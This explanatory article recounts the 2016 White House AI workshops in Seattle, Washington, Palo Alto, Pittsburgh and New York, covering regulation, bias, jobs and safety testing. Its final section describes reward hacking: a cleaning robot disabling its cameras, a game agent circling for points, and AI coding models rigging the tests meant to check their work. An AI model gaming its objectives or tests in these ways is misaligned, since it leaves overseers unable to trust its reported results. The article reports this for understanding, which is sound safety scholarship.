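# The Obama White House's 2016 public workshops on the future of artificial intelligence

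## Why did the White House hold public workshops on AI in 2016, and how were they organised?

In the early summer of 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI). It announced four of them at the start of May: one in Seattle on law and policy, one in Washington DC on social good, one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and one in New York on social and economic effects. The last took place on July 7. On October 12 the administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016; "the October report"), which made 23 recommendations.

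The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976, advises the president on science and technology. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across the federal departments, through committees and subcommittees whose members come from those departments. OSTP ran the public events, and an NSTC subcommittee wrote the October report. But the two bodies shared leaders. OSTP's director, then John Holdren, also managed the NSTC, and the OSTP official who led the workshops co-chaired the subcommittee.

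### AI in the spring of 2016

Researchers had worked on AI since the 1950s, with long stretches of disappointment. The National Science and Technology Council dated the wave of progress then under way to about 2010 and gave three causes that built on one another: large collections of data, better machine learning methods, and faster computers. In machine learning, engineers choose a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the model fits a set of examples. Under the older "expert system" approach, programmers worked with specialists to turn their criteria into rules coded by hand, which is little help with a task whose rules nobody can write down.

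Recognising what is in a photograph is such a task. In the ImageNet challenge, a public contest in labelling pictures, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. But researchers could also create images that looked like random noise to a human and that a trained model would label, with high confidence, as a specific object, so the low error rate did not show that the programs saw as people do.

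Then, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Experts had thought such a win was still years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AlphaGo beats human Go champ in milestone for artificial intelligence* (2016). In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), said the milestone had come a decade early.

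Industry was spending accordingly. The October report's drafters quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called machine learning "a core, transformative way" of rethinking everything the company did, and they noted that Ginni Rometty of IBM had spoken of betting her company on AI. (The articles they cited for both date from June 2016, when the workshops had already begun.)

All of these systems were what the National Science and Technology Council called Narrow AI, meaning they were built for one kind of task, such as translating text, driving a car or playing a strategic game. The council used General AI to mean a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Michael Garris, one of the officials behind the October report, explained the difference in his slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. A narrow system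 learns from thousands of labelled examples and cannot transfer its knowledge to another task, while a general one would learn from a few examples and apply what it had learned to new domains. The council thought the gap was wide because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to extend narrow solutions into general ones had therefore made little progress. Its technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away, though a footnote put expert estimates anywhere from 2030 to centuries away.

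Some well-known people were worried about what might lie beyond that point. The argument is that a machine good enough at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still, until the result was a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans and perhaps outside their control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both publicly warned of something like this. When the workshops were announced, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported the news in the context of recent talk of an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines. Readers in an online forum thread, *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* (2016), wondered about the timing, and one pointed to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. These reactions are evidence of the mood among people who followed the subject, but not of what officials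 were thinking.

The best source on why the White House held the workshops is Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, who ran the effort. He explained the reasons twice, first in an interview at the Seattle workshop for *The White House on the AI Revolution*, an episode of the Voices of VR podcast. Felten cited more discussion in the press, more investment from industry, uses of AI "popping up across the government", and policy questions already raised by technologies such as autonomous aircraft and self-driving cars. He last mentioned "a certain amount of chatter" about fears that "a few people" had about jobs or, in the long run, very intelligent systems.

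The second account dates from April 2017, after Felten had left government. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he gave three motives: intense interest from industry, advances in the laboratory, and the long-term concerns that Hawking and Musk had raised. He said that public talk of losing control to a superhuman machine "motivates government taking a look".

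The two lists mostly agree, but the later one includes the fear of superintelligence among its three reasons, while the earlier one treated it as chatter. The later list may be franker, because in Seattle Felten was speaking for an administration that had little wish to sound alarmed, but it is also a recollection from a year later. Felten did not mention AlphaGo on either occasion, so his explanations don't support the idea that its match in Seoul helped prompt the workshops, although they were announced exactly seven weeks after the last game.

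Self-driving cars and drones probably deserve more weight than they usually get in explanations of the workshops. In *Princeton at the White House*, a PrincetonInfo profile, Felten recalled that self-driving cars never came up in President Obama's first term but had become a pressing matter by the end of the second. A federal department had to make rules for this kind of AI whether or not anyone was worried about the distant future.

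### The announcement of May 3

Felten announced the series in a White House blog post on May 3, 2016, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduced at length. He wrote that AI was "confined to narrow, specific tasks" and nothing like the adaptable intelligence of humans, but that it could help doctors diagnose disease and teachers fit lessons to each pupil. He said it would create some jobs and phase out others, and that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways", which made them harder to predict and control as people came to rely on them.

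The post made four announcements. OSTP would co-host four public workshops, two of them with the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy. A new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee) would meet for the first time the following week. The government would try to use AI more itself, for instance through pilot projects in federal agencies, and Felten singled out fields not usually associated with advanced technology, including social welfare, criminal justice and mental health. Finally, the workshops would feed into a public report due before the end of the year.

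OSTP was less definite about the public report in June, when it wrote in a formal notice that the workshops and the subcommittee's work "may feed into" one. Felten, speaking in Seattle between the May promise and the June notice, had still said that everything, including public comments, would go into "a big public report" in the autumn.

The NSTC chartered the AI subcommittee on May 6, to run until the end of July 2017. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor, the Social Security Administration and the Central Intelligence Agency, and from seven offices of the president's own staff. Felten co-chaired it with Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. Its charter gave it seven functions, mostly advising or coordinating, and no power to regulate. Garris said the subcommittee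 drafted the October report from May to September, so writing began in the month of the first workshop. The drafters could use what speakers told them, but they did not wait for the workshops to end before deciding what the report would cover.

Felten was an unusual person for the job. He was a Princeton professor of computer science who had become known for showing how to defeat the recording industry's copy protection and how to take over a voting machine. He had also joined a lawsuit over mass surveillance against the National Security Agency, which had a seat on the subcommittee he co-chaired. He spent 20 months at the White House, where he reported to the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, and he told Princeton that AI probably took up most of his time there. He called himself the "quarterback" of the initiative.

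Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, ran it with him. She was the subcommittee's executive secretary and the contact for public comments. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, later hired her as its first executive director and described her as co-director of the whole White House initiative.

### Four workshops, then five

The series as the October report's drafters listed it had five events.

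| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium |
| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
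| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | National Economic Council; New York University |

The university's School of Law and its Tech Policy Lab hosted the Seattle workshop. The Washington workshop's co-hosts were the main scholarly society of AI researchers and a body that brings computer scientists together to propose new research directions. The university's Information Law Institute hosted the New York workshop, with support from the research arms of Google and Microsoft, two companies with a direct stake in the subject. The National Economic Council took part in the events on legal or economic questions, but not in the more technical ones.

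Accounts that give five events rather than four include the one at Stanford. Felten had not included it in May, and OSTP's formal notice, which appeared four days after it took place, still referred to four workshops. By September, Felten and Lyons were writing of five events. Unlike the others, the Stanford evening was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, which the US government was holding on the campus that week. Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016) announced the event in advance and named OSTP as joint host, so the drafters had good reason to count it.

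More than 300 people came to the Stanford workshop to hear 15 speakers in four hours, according to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016). Its chairs were two Stanford professors, Russ Altman, who works on medicine and biology, and Fei-Fei Li, who directed the university's AI laboratory. Both had told the university's news service beforehand that no single policy could suit every use of AI. Altman thought the existing approval process for drugs and medical devices could handle much of the AI coming to medicine, while other industries might have to rethink their procedures quickly. Smith gave the government's keynote and asked, "How are we going to make sure we are bringing everyone into this conversation?" The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project, also co-hosted the workshop. Its members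 were about to publish their first report, on AI in city life by 2030, which the October report cited for the history of the field.

The public could attend each event's talks and panels or watch them online. The outside co-hosts also arranged separate, closed meetings or conference sessions, which government staff attended too. In Pittsburgh, the experts had a separate day. Felten said in Seattle that he and his colleagues had been going to private meetings "with various parties", including one that day. He did not expect the public sessions to settle anything. The aim was "to have a good conversation", and he went home with "a nice pile of business cards". The workshops' influence is hard to trace because officials might have picked up ideas from recorded panels, closed sessions or informal conversations, and only the panels left a public record.

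The National Science and Technology Council reported that more than 2,000 people attended the public events in person and more than 3,500 watched the Washington livestream. It gave no viewing figures for the other cities and did not break down the in-person total, which may count some people more than once because officials and researchers could go to several events. Stanford's 300 or so attendees would be about a seventh of that total.

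### The request for information

People who could not attend could still comment in writing. On June 27, OSTP formally invited written comments on AI through a request for information (RFI). Three of the five events were already over and Pittsburgh was a day away, so the comments could inform the October report but had little chance to influence the workshops. Anyone could submit up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or post until July 22.

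The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out eleven topics in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The first four were those of the announced workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Most of the rest concerned research, and they suggest what OSTP thought the workshops would miss. OSTP asked about the most pressing questions and biggest gaps in the field, data sets that would speed up development, and ways to encourage work across disciplines. It also asked how universities could keep their AI teachers as student numbers grew rapidly, and whether prizes or advance promises to buy a product could encourage companies to address neglected social needs, such as training for low-paid workers. The eleventh topic was open to any other comments.

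The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) received 161 responses to its *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Felten and Lyons (2016) announced their release on September 6. The report came out a little over a month later, in October, and its drafters drew on the responses for a claim about regulation. The responses vary widely in length and detail. The first is an essay of several pages from Skymind, an AI company, on city infrastructure, medicine and the millions of American jobs that depend on trucking. Another, a few entries later, reads in full "Use Clarke's three laws!" (presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics). A respondent signing as "Concerned Truck Driver" warned that AI research would automate the job away.

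Organisations also responded, including the Computing Community Consortium, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, as Helen Wright (2016) reported in *The Future of AI* on the consortium's blog. The figure of 161 also counts some people more than once, because OSTP published what it received without merging anything. Among the first 17 entries, one man appears three times, with a separate comment on each of three topics, and a student appears twice with the same text.

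## What was said about law, public benefit and the economy in Seattle, Washington and New York?

### Law and governance in Seattle

On the afternoon of May 24, the first workshop filled an auditorium at the University of Washington's law school. Boyle (2016), in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, described the event as more about machines that refuse loans or crash cars than about machines that take over the world. The central question was whether the government should regulate AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016).

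Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle research laboratory, gave the keynote and thought it was far too early. He said machine learning was still in its Dark Ages, because the systems generally worked well only on well-structured problems such as board games and highway driving. He also saw harm in not using AI. He said hospital errors were the third leading cause of death in the United States, and AI could help.

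But Etzioni wanted the makers held responsible. He said deep learning, the many-layered kind of machine learning behind most of the recent progress, was "still 99 percent human work", and "'My robot did it' is not an excuse." If people do nearly all the work, the law can hold them responsible without a new category for machines.

That argument gets weaker the less those people can foresee. Conn (2016) recounts in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that Etzioni, asked about this by an audience member, agreed that more complex software would bring more unexpected behaviour. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the university, said that learning systems often fail in ways that people do not, so their behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to predict. Negligence law usually asks whether a careful person could have foreseen the harm. A developer might therefore have a better excuse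 than "my robot did it" by arguing that nobody could have known what the robot would do.

Etzioni thought there was ample time to deal with General AI later, and many of the speakers also kept to the near term. Conn, who was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, looked for a connection between near-term issues and General AI. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an audience member who led the ethics panel of the AI company Lucid, thought that citizens' rights already required today's automated decisions to be easier to explain, and that making them so would also make later systems clearer.

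The programme that the University of Washington published beforehand listed two panels after the keynote. The first was about decisions that companies and public bodies make with AI. Ryan Calo, the law professor who helped organise the workshop, had given an example that week to KNKX, a local public radio station. He described someone being on a no-fly list because a program had combed through a lot of data and produced a likelihood that they were a problem, rather than because of a dossier they could read, and asked, "How do you appeal that?"

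The panel discussed a recent case, an algorithm that predicted who would commit further crimes and appeared to be biased against black people. This was probably the risk score that the news organisation ProPublica had written about the day before. Jack Balkin, of Yale Law School, thought the problem was "humans using technological tools to oppress other humans" in finance, criminal justice and education, rather than the AI itself.

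Several of the academics supported a legal remedy that would treat people who collect large amounts of data and use AI as "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, to act loyally and carefully on another person's behalf. Clients have to tell fiduciaries private things and usually can't judge the quality of their work, so an ordinary contract protects them poorly. Information fiduciaries would owe similar duties of good faith and trustworthiness. According to MIT Technology Review, they might break these duties by, for example, training a system on poor data or building old prejudices about race, age or gender into an algorithm.

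The idea is attractive partly because it needs no legal definition of AI and no new regulator. The duty comes from a firm's relationship with the people whose data it holds, so it would still apply when the technology changed. But it fits a search engine or a health app better than the risk score the panel was discussing, because a defendant does not choose the company that built the score, and that company's customer is the court. A duty of good faith also does little about unintended bias.

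The idea is still being discussed, though. The call for the Information Law Institute's *Workshop on Fiduciary Duties and AI* invites lawyers, computer scientists and others to New York University, on a date still to be set. *Fiduciary Duties and AI*, apparently a longer call for the same event, is about AI agents that manage people's health information or make financial decisions for them. Because these agents act for a particular person, they are much closer to lawyers than risk scores are.

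Other speakers wanted ways to check decisions from outside. The National Science and Technology Council reported that an unnamed speaker at one of these workshops compared handing decisions to machines with handing them to administrative agencies. Legislators delegate to agencies because the agencies have expertise, but they also limit the agencies' authority, require openness and give people a right to due process. Some speakers wanted an equivalent theory for decisions handed to machines. Kate Crawford, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, said transparency is difficult when a program is in effect a black box. She said public institutions would need staff who understood the limits and biases of data, and suggested teaching students ethics alongside programming.

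The second panel discussed machines that move about. Questions in the advance programme included when the government might trust robots to deliver the mail and how safe a self-flying aircraft must be before it carries parcels. "It depends," said Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in self-driving cars.

In his fuller answer, he said each company should make a public case for the safety of its vehicles, set its own measures of safety and monitor them for as long as the vehicles are in use. In *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*, a press extract posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argued against government design rules because the technology was still developing and early requirements could stop someone from building a safer machine. He wanted firms to try different approaches so that the public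 could compare them.

The difficulty is that a company would choose the test it then has to pass. Making the case in public helps, because rivals and critics can attack a weak measure, but somebody must still decide whether the case is good enough, and Smith himself asked who that would be.

Neither the White House nor its hosts wanted a general AI law. Felten said the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI", and that the challenge was to keep AI "safe, controllable, and predictable as it gets smarter". Calo said the idea was to use the government's "many other levers", including coordination among agencies and the power to choose what it buys. Purchasing could matter a good deal for something like a no-fly list, because a government that buys or commissions a system can insist on an explanation or a means of appeal without passing an AI law.

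### AI for social good in Washington

Two weeks later, on June 7, the speakers in Washington mostly presented things they had built. *Artificial Intelligence For Social Good* (2016), the programme page from the Computing Research Association, lists fifteen talks at the Willard hotel between 8:30 a.m. and 1:45 p.m. The association is the parent body of the Computing Community Consortium. There were panels on cities, the environment, health and public welfare, and then two keynotes. Each panel had 45 or 50 minutes for three or four short talks and discussion, so there was little time for argument.

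Felten, Lyons and a third OSTP official, Jason Schultz, sat on the organising committee with Ann Drobnis of the consortium and six academics, Gregory Hager, David Parkes, Amy Greenwald, Fei Fang, Stephen Smith and Milind Tambe. Smith and Tambe also gave talks about their own projects. Every organiser except Felten co-wrote the workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), as did two other speakers, Rayid Ghani and Suchi Saria. Many of the figures that follow therefore come from people describing their own work.

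Smith, of Carnegie Mellon University, talked about traffic lights. Most signals run on a fixed timetable, which engineers work out from average traffic at one point in time and which soon goes out of date. Smith's system, Surtrac, detects the vehicles approaching a junction and continually divides the green time among the different directions. In its first trial, in the East End of Pittsburgh, journeys through the network took 25 percent less time, waits fell by more than 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent. The trial grew to 50 junctions, and the city had plans and money for 150 more. (The same report blames congestion in American cities for 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, which is more than the whole world emits. Conn's figure from the workshop was 56 billion pounds.)

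Smith admitted that his group had overlooked pedestrians in an early version of the program. A program that improves only the measure it is given can make things worse for people the measure leaves out, in this case pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

Tanya Berger-Wolf, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, counted wild animals using tourists' holiday photographs from sites such as Flickr and Facebook. Software found the animals in each picture, identified the species and then, if the animal had stripes, wrinkles or some other distinctive texture, identified the individual. This last step made the pictures useful for a census because it prevented the same animal from being counted more than once.

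Tambe, of the University of Southern California, had earlier used game theory to plan security at airports and ports, and was now applying it to poaching in places such as Uganda and Malaysia. In his system, a machine learning model uses records of past poaching to predict where poachers are likely to go. A second program then plans the rangers' patrols to deter as much poaching as possible at the lowest cost. Game theory usually assumes a perfectly rational opponent, but Tambe's group modeled how poachers had actually behaved.

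Eric Elster, a military surgeon, spoke about severe combat wounds, which can do further harm if they are closed too early or too late. He told the audience that each of them would probably be misdiagnosed at least once, because doctors still relied on what they could see. His research programme was building tools that use patient data to predict complications, and Hager and colleagues described three of them. Military doctors had been using one, for dangerous fungal infections, since 2014. A second, which predicts who needs a massive blood transfusion, was in a two-year trial at a civilian hospital. The third predicts when a wound is ready to close. Its trial had not begun, so the largest benefits cited, outcomes better by "as much as 68%" and savings of $3.4 billion a year, were still only hoped for.

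The same caution applies to Ghani's work at the University of Chicago. His group built a model to predict which of the city's children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could visit before a child fell ill instead of after. Chicago had about 200,000 buildings from before the ban on lead paint and could not inspect them all. But the health department was still running a trial to find out whether the predictions were any good.

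Two White House officials, Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann, described the difficulty of using biased programs in criminal justice. Ghani also worked on policing, and his group's model used records of complaints, dispatches and training to estimate each officer's risk of being in a harmful incident with the public. Compared with the existing warning system, it correctly identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have such an incident within a year, and it cut false alarms by 50 to 60 percent. The hope was that supervisors would offer those officers help beforehand. Calo's question about how to appeal could also apply to officers wrongly marked as a risk.

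Tom Dietterich, of Oregon State University, explained where such bias comes from. Volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds, he told Conn, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both sets of records partly reflect where people looked. Statisticians can model this and correct for it if the searches covered enough different kinds of places, but he said nothing can be done when the bias is extreme. His comparison may understate the problem, because misdirected policing, unlike misdirected birdwatching, can harm people. Hanna Wallach, of Microsoft Research, said that errors matter more "when data points are human", and that computer scientists and social scientists too often talked past each other.

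The organisers thought academia was also an obstacle to using AI for public benefit. AI conferences ran on a cycle of about six months and rewarded better methods, while a project to reduce lead poisoning takes years to show results. Researchers could damage their careers by taking on such projects. Hager and colleagues asked for new places to publish this work and for prestigious awards.

### Inequality, work and data in New York

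The last workshop, "AI Now" on July 7, was more critical. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, co-chaired it and limited it to the next five to ten years and to four themes: inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. About 100 experts, who had received briefing papers on each theme, spent the day in a closed session, according to the AI Now Institute, and the public joined them for the evening. Crawford told the audience that the questions were who would benefit most from these systems, who would decide how they worked and "who is going to face the risks", as NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) reported.

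AI programs have norms built into them, meaning somebody's choices about what is acceptable. Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, said, "I want the people we elect controlling those norms, not the technology itself." She wanted algorithms to be open to testing and inspection, with "some kind of warranty", and thought AI might need something like the safety tests and consumer reviews that physical products get.

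According to the news site GeekWire, she described an earlier study in which she had found that Google's advertising system offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black, such as Latanya. She said she had asked Google's representatives to change this and "they chose not to do so". She made this criticism at an event that Google helped to pay for. GeekWire gave only her side. Her story is also an argument against relying on publicity alone, because an outsider had found the problem and told the company but could not make it act.

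Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that used a million digitised eye scans to train a program to spot early signs of disease. He stressed that an independent panel reviewed the company's British work, that the privacy rules were stricter than American ones, and that DeepMind had set up forums for patients and clinicians. "In the United States, you just get the data," Sweeney told him, adding that he could probably "jump-start much faster" there. GeekWire reported a hint of sarcasm in her remarks. She presumably meant that some of these safeguards came from British law, and that patients at an American hospital could not count on them.

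### Jason Furman's speech

The administration's main statement on AI and jobs at the workshops was "Is This Time Different?", a speech by Jason Furman, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) put the underlying question bluntly: "Will we all be thrown out of work?"

Furman rejected both the very pessimistic and the very optimistic answers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016). Labour markets had adjusted when technology made kinds of work obsolete before, but those changes had also added to inequality, and he thought this could happen again. Without the right policies, automation could push some people out of the workforce. His council's analysis suggested that the harm would fall mainly on low-wage jobs, and that the pay gap between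 more and less educated workers might widen.

Despite these reasons for caution, Furman said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". He was concerned about productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work, which largely determines how fast living standards can rise. He said the country had seen a good deal of innovation in robotics and AI over the past decade but would need "a much faster pace" to "really move the dial on productivity growth".

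The October report, in a chapter that drew on the speech, cited research that found robots had added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. That was just over a tenth of total growth, a large contribution from one technology. Furman also wanted more money for research. His council calculated that doubling or even tripling the country's research spending across all fields would produce enough extra economic growth to outweigh the cost.

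Furman's two worries conflict, since the faster AI spreads, the sooner it reaches low-wage jobs. He needed policy to reconcile them, but he opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Basic Income News (2016) objected that he had not dealt with the full range of arguments that two of its supporters, Robin Chase and Martin Ford, had made at a White House discussion two days earlier. Computerworld reported that in December, when the administration published its report on automation and the economy, Furman still said the biggest concern was too little AI.

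Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studied how people work with machines, doubted that all of this automation was worth having. People often named care of the elderly as an opportunity for robots, and she asked what grounds there were "to believe that a robot could engage in the work of care". She preferred paying carers more or finding better ways for old people to live. Care takes many hours, which is a problem for an economist worried about productivity, but Suchman saw those hours as much of its value. Her proposal would also have raised pay for some of the workers Furman expected automation to hurt.

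### From a symposium to an institute

The organisers turned the discussions into the *AI Now 2016 Report*, which covered the four themes and made recommendations to the people who build, use, govern and assess AI. The symposium became an annual event, and by the following year there was an AI Now Institute at New York University, with an official launch planned for November 2017. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) covers labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. It no longer has a separate heading for healthcare but adds one for civil rights.

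Crawford and Whittaker founded and led the AI Now Institute, whose *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) described it as the first university research centre devoted to AI's social significance. More than 1,000 people registered for that year's symposium. The institute had also become much firmer on the question that opened the series in Seattle. The report's first recommendation was that governments "need to regulate AI" by giving more power to the agencies that already oversaw particular sectors.

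## What was said about safety and control in Pittsburgh?

Carnegie Mellon University held its own technical workshop in Pittsburgh on June 27, 2016. The next day, the university and OSTP held the public workshop on safety and control as part of the White House series. William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who organised the public workshop, opened both days with Felten.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers for each day. The first day's speakers included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Andrew Moore, then Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute; and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The public day had four panels with 17 speakers, including Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies; Andrew Grotto of the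 National Security Council; Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of AI; and Sarah Loos of Google.

The university intended the first day as preparation for the second. The October report later used ideas from both Moore and Amodei and attributed them to the workshop on safety and control, although both men had spoken on the university's day.

Much of what follows comes from the notes of one attendee, who was mainly interested in whether people could control a very advanced AI. The attendee warned that the notes leave out much that didn't bear on that question, so they make superintelligence look like a more frequent topic than it was. Other records confirm parts of the notes. According to the notes, the Pittsburgh event grew out of an idea Felten had in 2015, before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

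### A construction zone on a rainy night

The organisers illustrated the problem with a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. In the university's press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) added that the car might need to get a human driver's attention and hand over control.

Rain, darkness and roadworks are each common, but a self-driving car's training examples may include nothing like all three at once, when cones contradict the painted lanes, headlights glare off the wet road and a worker waves traffic onto the wrong side. The National Science and Technology Council described this problem as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" with many things the designers did not anticipate.

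Engineers can't test every case. If ten features of a road scene could each take ten values, there would be ten billion combinations, and a real scene has far more than ten features. Driving the car and counting crashes is slow too. The council put the death rate on American roads at about one per 100 million vehicle miles. A car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its makers could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was no higher.

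This is harder if the software changes as it learns, because the miles that an earlier version drove are weaker evidence about the current one. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told the first day's audience that learning systems don't fit the usual practice of testing a product before release. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the further difficulty that these systems will meet other learning systems, which are built separately and also change.

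Mike Wagner, also of Carnegie Mellon, showed that it can be hard even to state what a safe car should do. He displayed the requirement "The car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk", with brackets around "stop", "pedestrians" and "in a crosswalk". Each of those terms needs a definition that settles, for instance, whether a person with one foot off the kerb is in the crosswalk. Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification is what users need. Wagner quoted the aviation industry's software standard, under which validation includes showing that the requirements are complete. With machine learning, training pictures replace a written definition of a pedestrian, so an inspector may have no written requirement to check.

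### How to check a system that learns

Moore argued that because AI algorithms were so opaque, extensive testing was the best protection. He said developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and write a specialised test for each. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated the need for such tests with a program that captioned photographs. It was accurate on a high percentage of pictures, but it labelled some close-up photos of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The average score did not reveal the error, but a test of how the program labelled faces could have found it.

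Moore's method covers only bad outcomes that somebody has already thought of. According to the notes, he also discussed theorem proving, in which a computer checks a mathematical argument that a system can never enter an unsafe state. A proof might show that a car that always keeps a certain gap can stop in time whatever the car in front does. It would cover every case, including those nobody had listed, but it would depend on assumptions about the brakes, the road and the sensors that can all be false in the rain.

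Loos pointed out such proofs can take an enormous amount of computing, because the number of possible behaviours multiplies quickly. Moore thought attempting one was still useful, since it often turns up unsafe cases the designers had missed.

Horvitz and Dietterich both wanted protection against what a system's designers had failed to represent at all. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich distinguished "known unknowns", the uncertainties a program can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models leave out. A self-driving car might estimate how slippery a wet road is, a known unknown, but have no concept of a person in a mascot costume, an unknown unknown.

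One of their remedies was to run several models side by side and investigate a problem that shows up in any of them. The benefit depends on how differently the models fail. If two models each miss one pedestrian in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. If they learned from the same pictures and share blind spots, both could miss the same pedestrian close to once in a hundred cases.

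Dietterich therefore also suggested giving a system more than one way to represent each concept, so that an object has to fit several descriptions before the system is confident about what it is. He recommended searching creatively for flaws, although such searches can't show that none remain.

Matheny named four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. He also wanted the systems to have "auditability", presented as a weaker form of explainability. Presumably an auditor could establish what information a system had used and how, even if nobody could give a satisfying reason for the result. That would somewhat help the person on a no-fly list whom Calo had described in Seattle, though less than an explanation would.

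Intelligence agencies were particularly interested in what Matheny called "corner cases", unlikely events with very high stakes. Machine learning does worst on these because there are so few past examples to learn from. Matheny also asked for benchmarks of progress in AI, which he considered important for global security.

The National Science and Technology Council named safety engineering as the common theme of the workshop. Builders of aircraft and power plants have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a design is acceptably safe. Speakers wanted AI developers to learn from that experience, but they did not want the government to dictate designs. According to the notes, nobody on a panel that discussed the question would say the government should regulate designs. The panellists preferred guidance and standards for certification, much as the speakers in Seattle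 had.

### The cleaning robot

On June 27, Amodei presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that Google had announced five days earlier. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine learning systems. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and describes five research problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example.

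The first two problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective (the numerical score it learns to maximise). Suppose the robot earns points for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If the score does not account for the vase, the robot loses no points by knocking it over, which is called a negative side effect. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything the robot should leave alone.

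Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version would measure how far a room's present state is from its starting state. But a robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by others, such as a person rearranging the furniture. A better version would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even that fails in some cases, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

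The second problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it was given without doing what its designers wanted. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can disable its own cameras. Amodei gave another example in a recorded talk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The amount of detergent a robot uses might be an almost perfect guide to how much it cleans, but if the designers start to reward detergent use, the robot pours the bottle away. (The recording is almost certainly from June 27, because Amodei refers to earlier speakers called Bill and Eric.) Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

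Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. In December 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to score well in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets again and again, without ever finishing the race. By 2025, researchers had repeatedly caught AI coding models rigging the tests meant to check their work instead of fixing the code.

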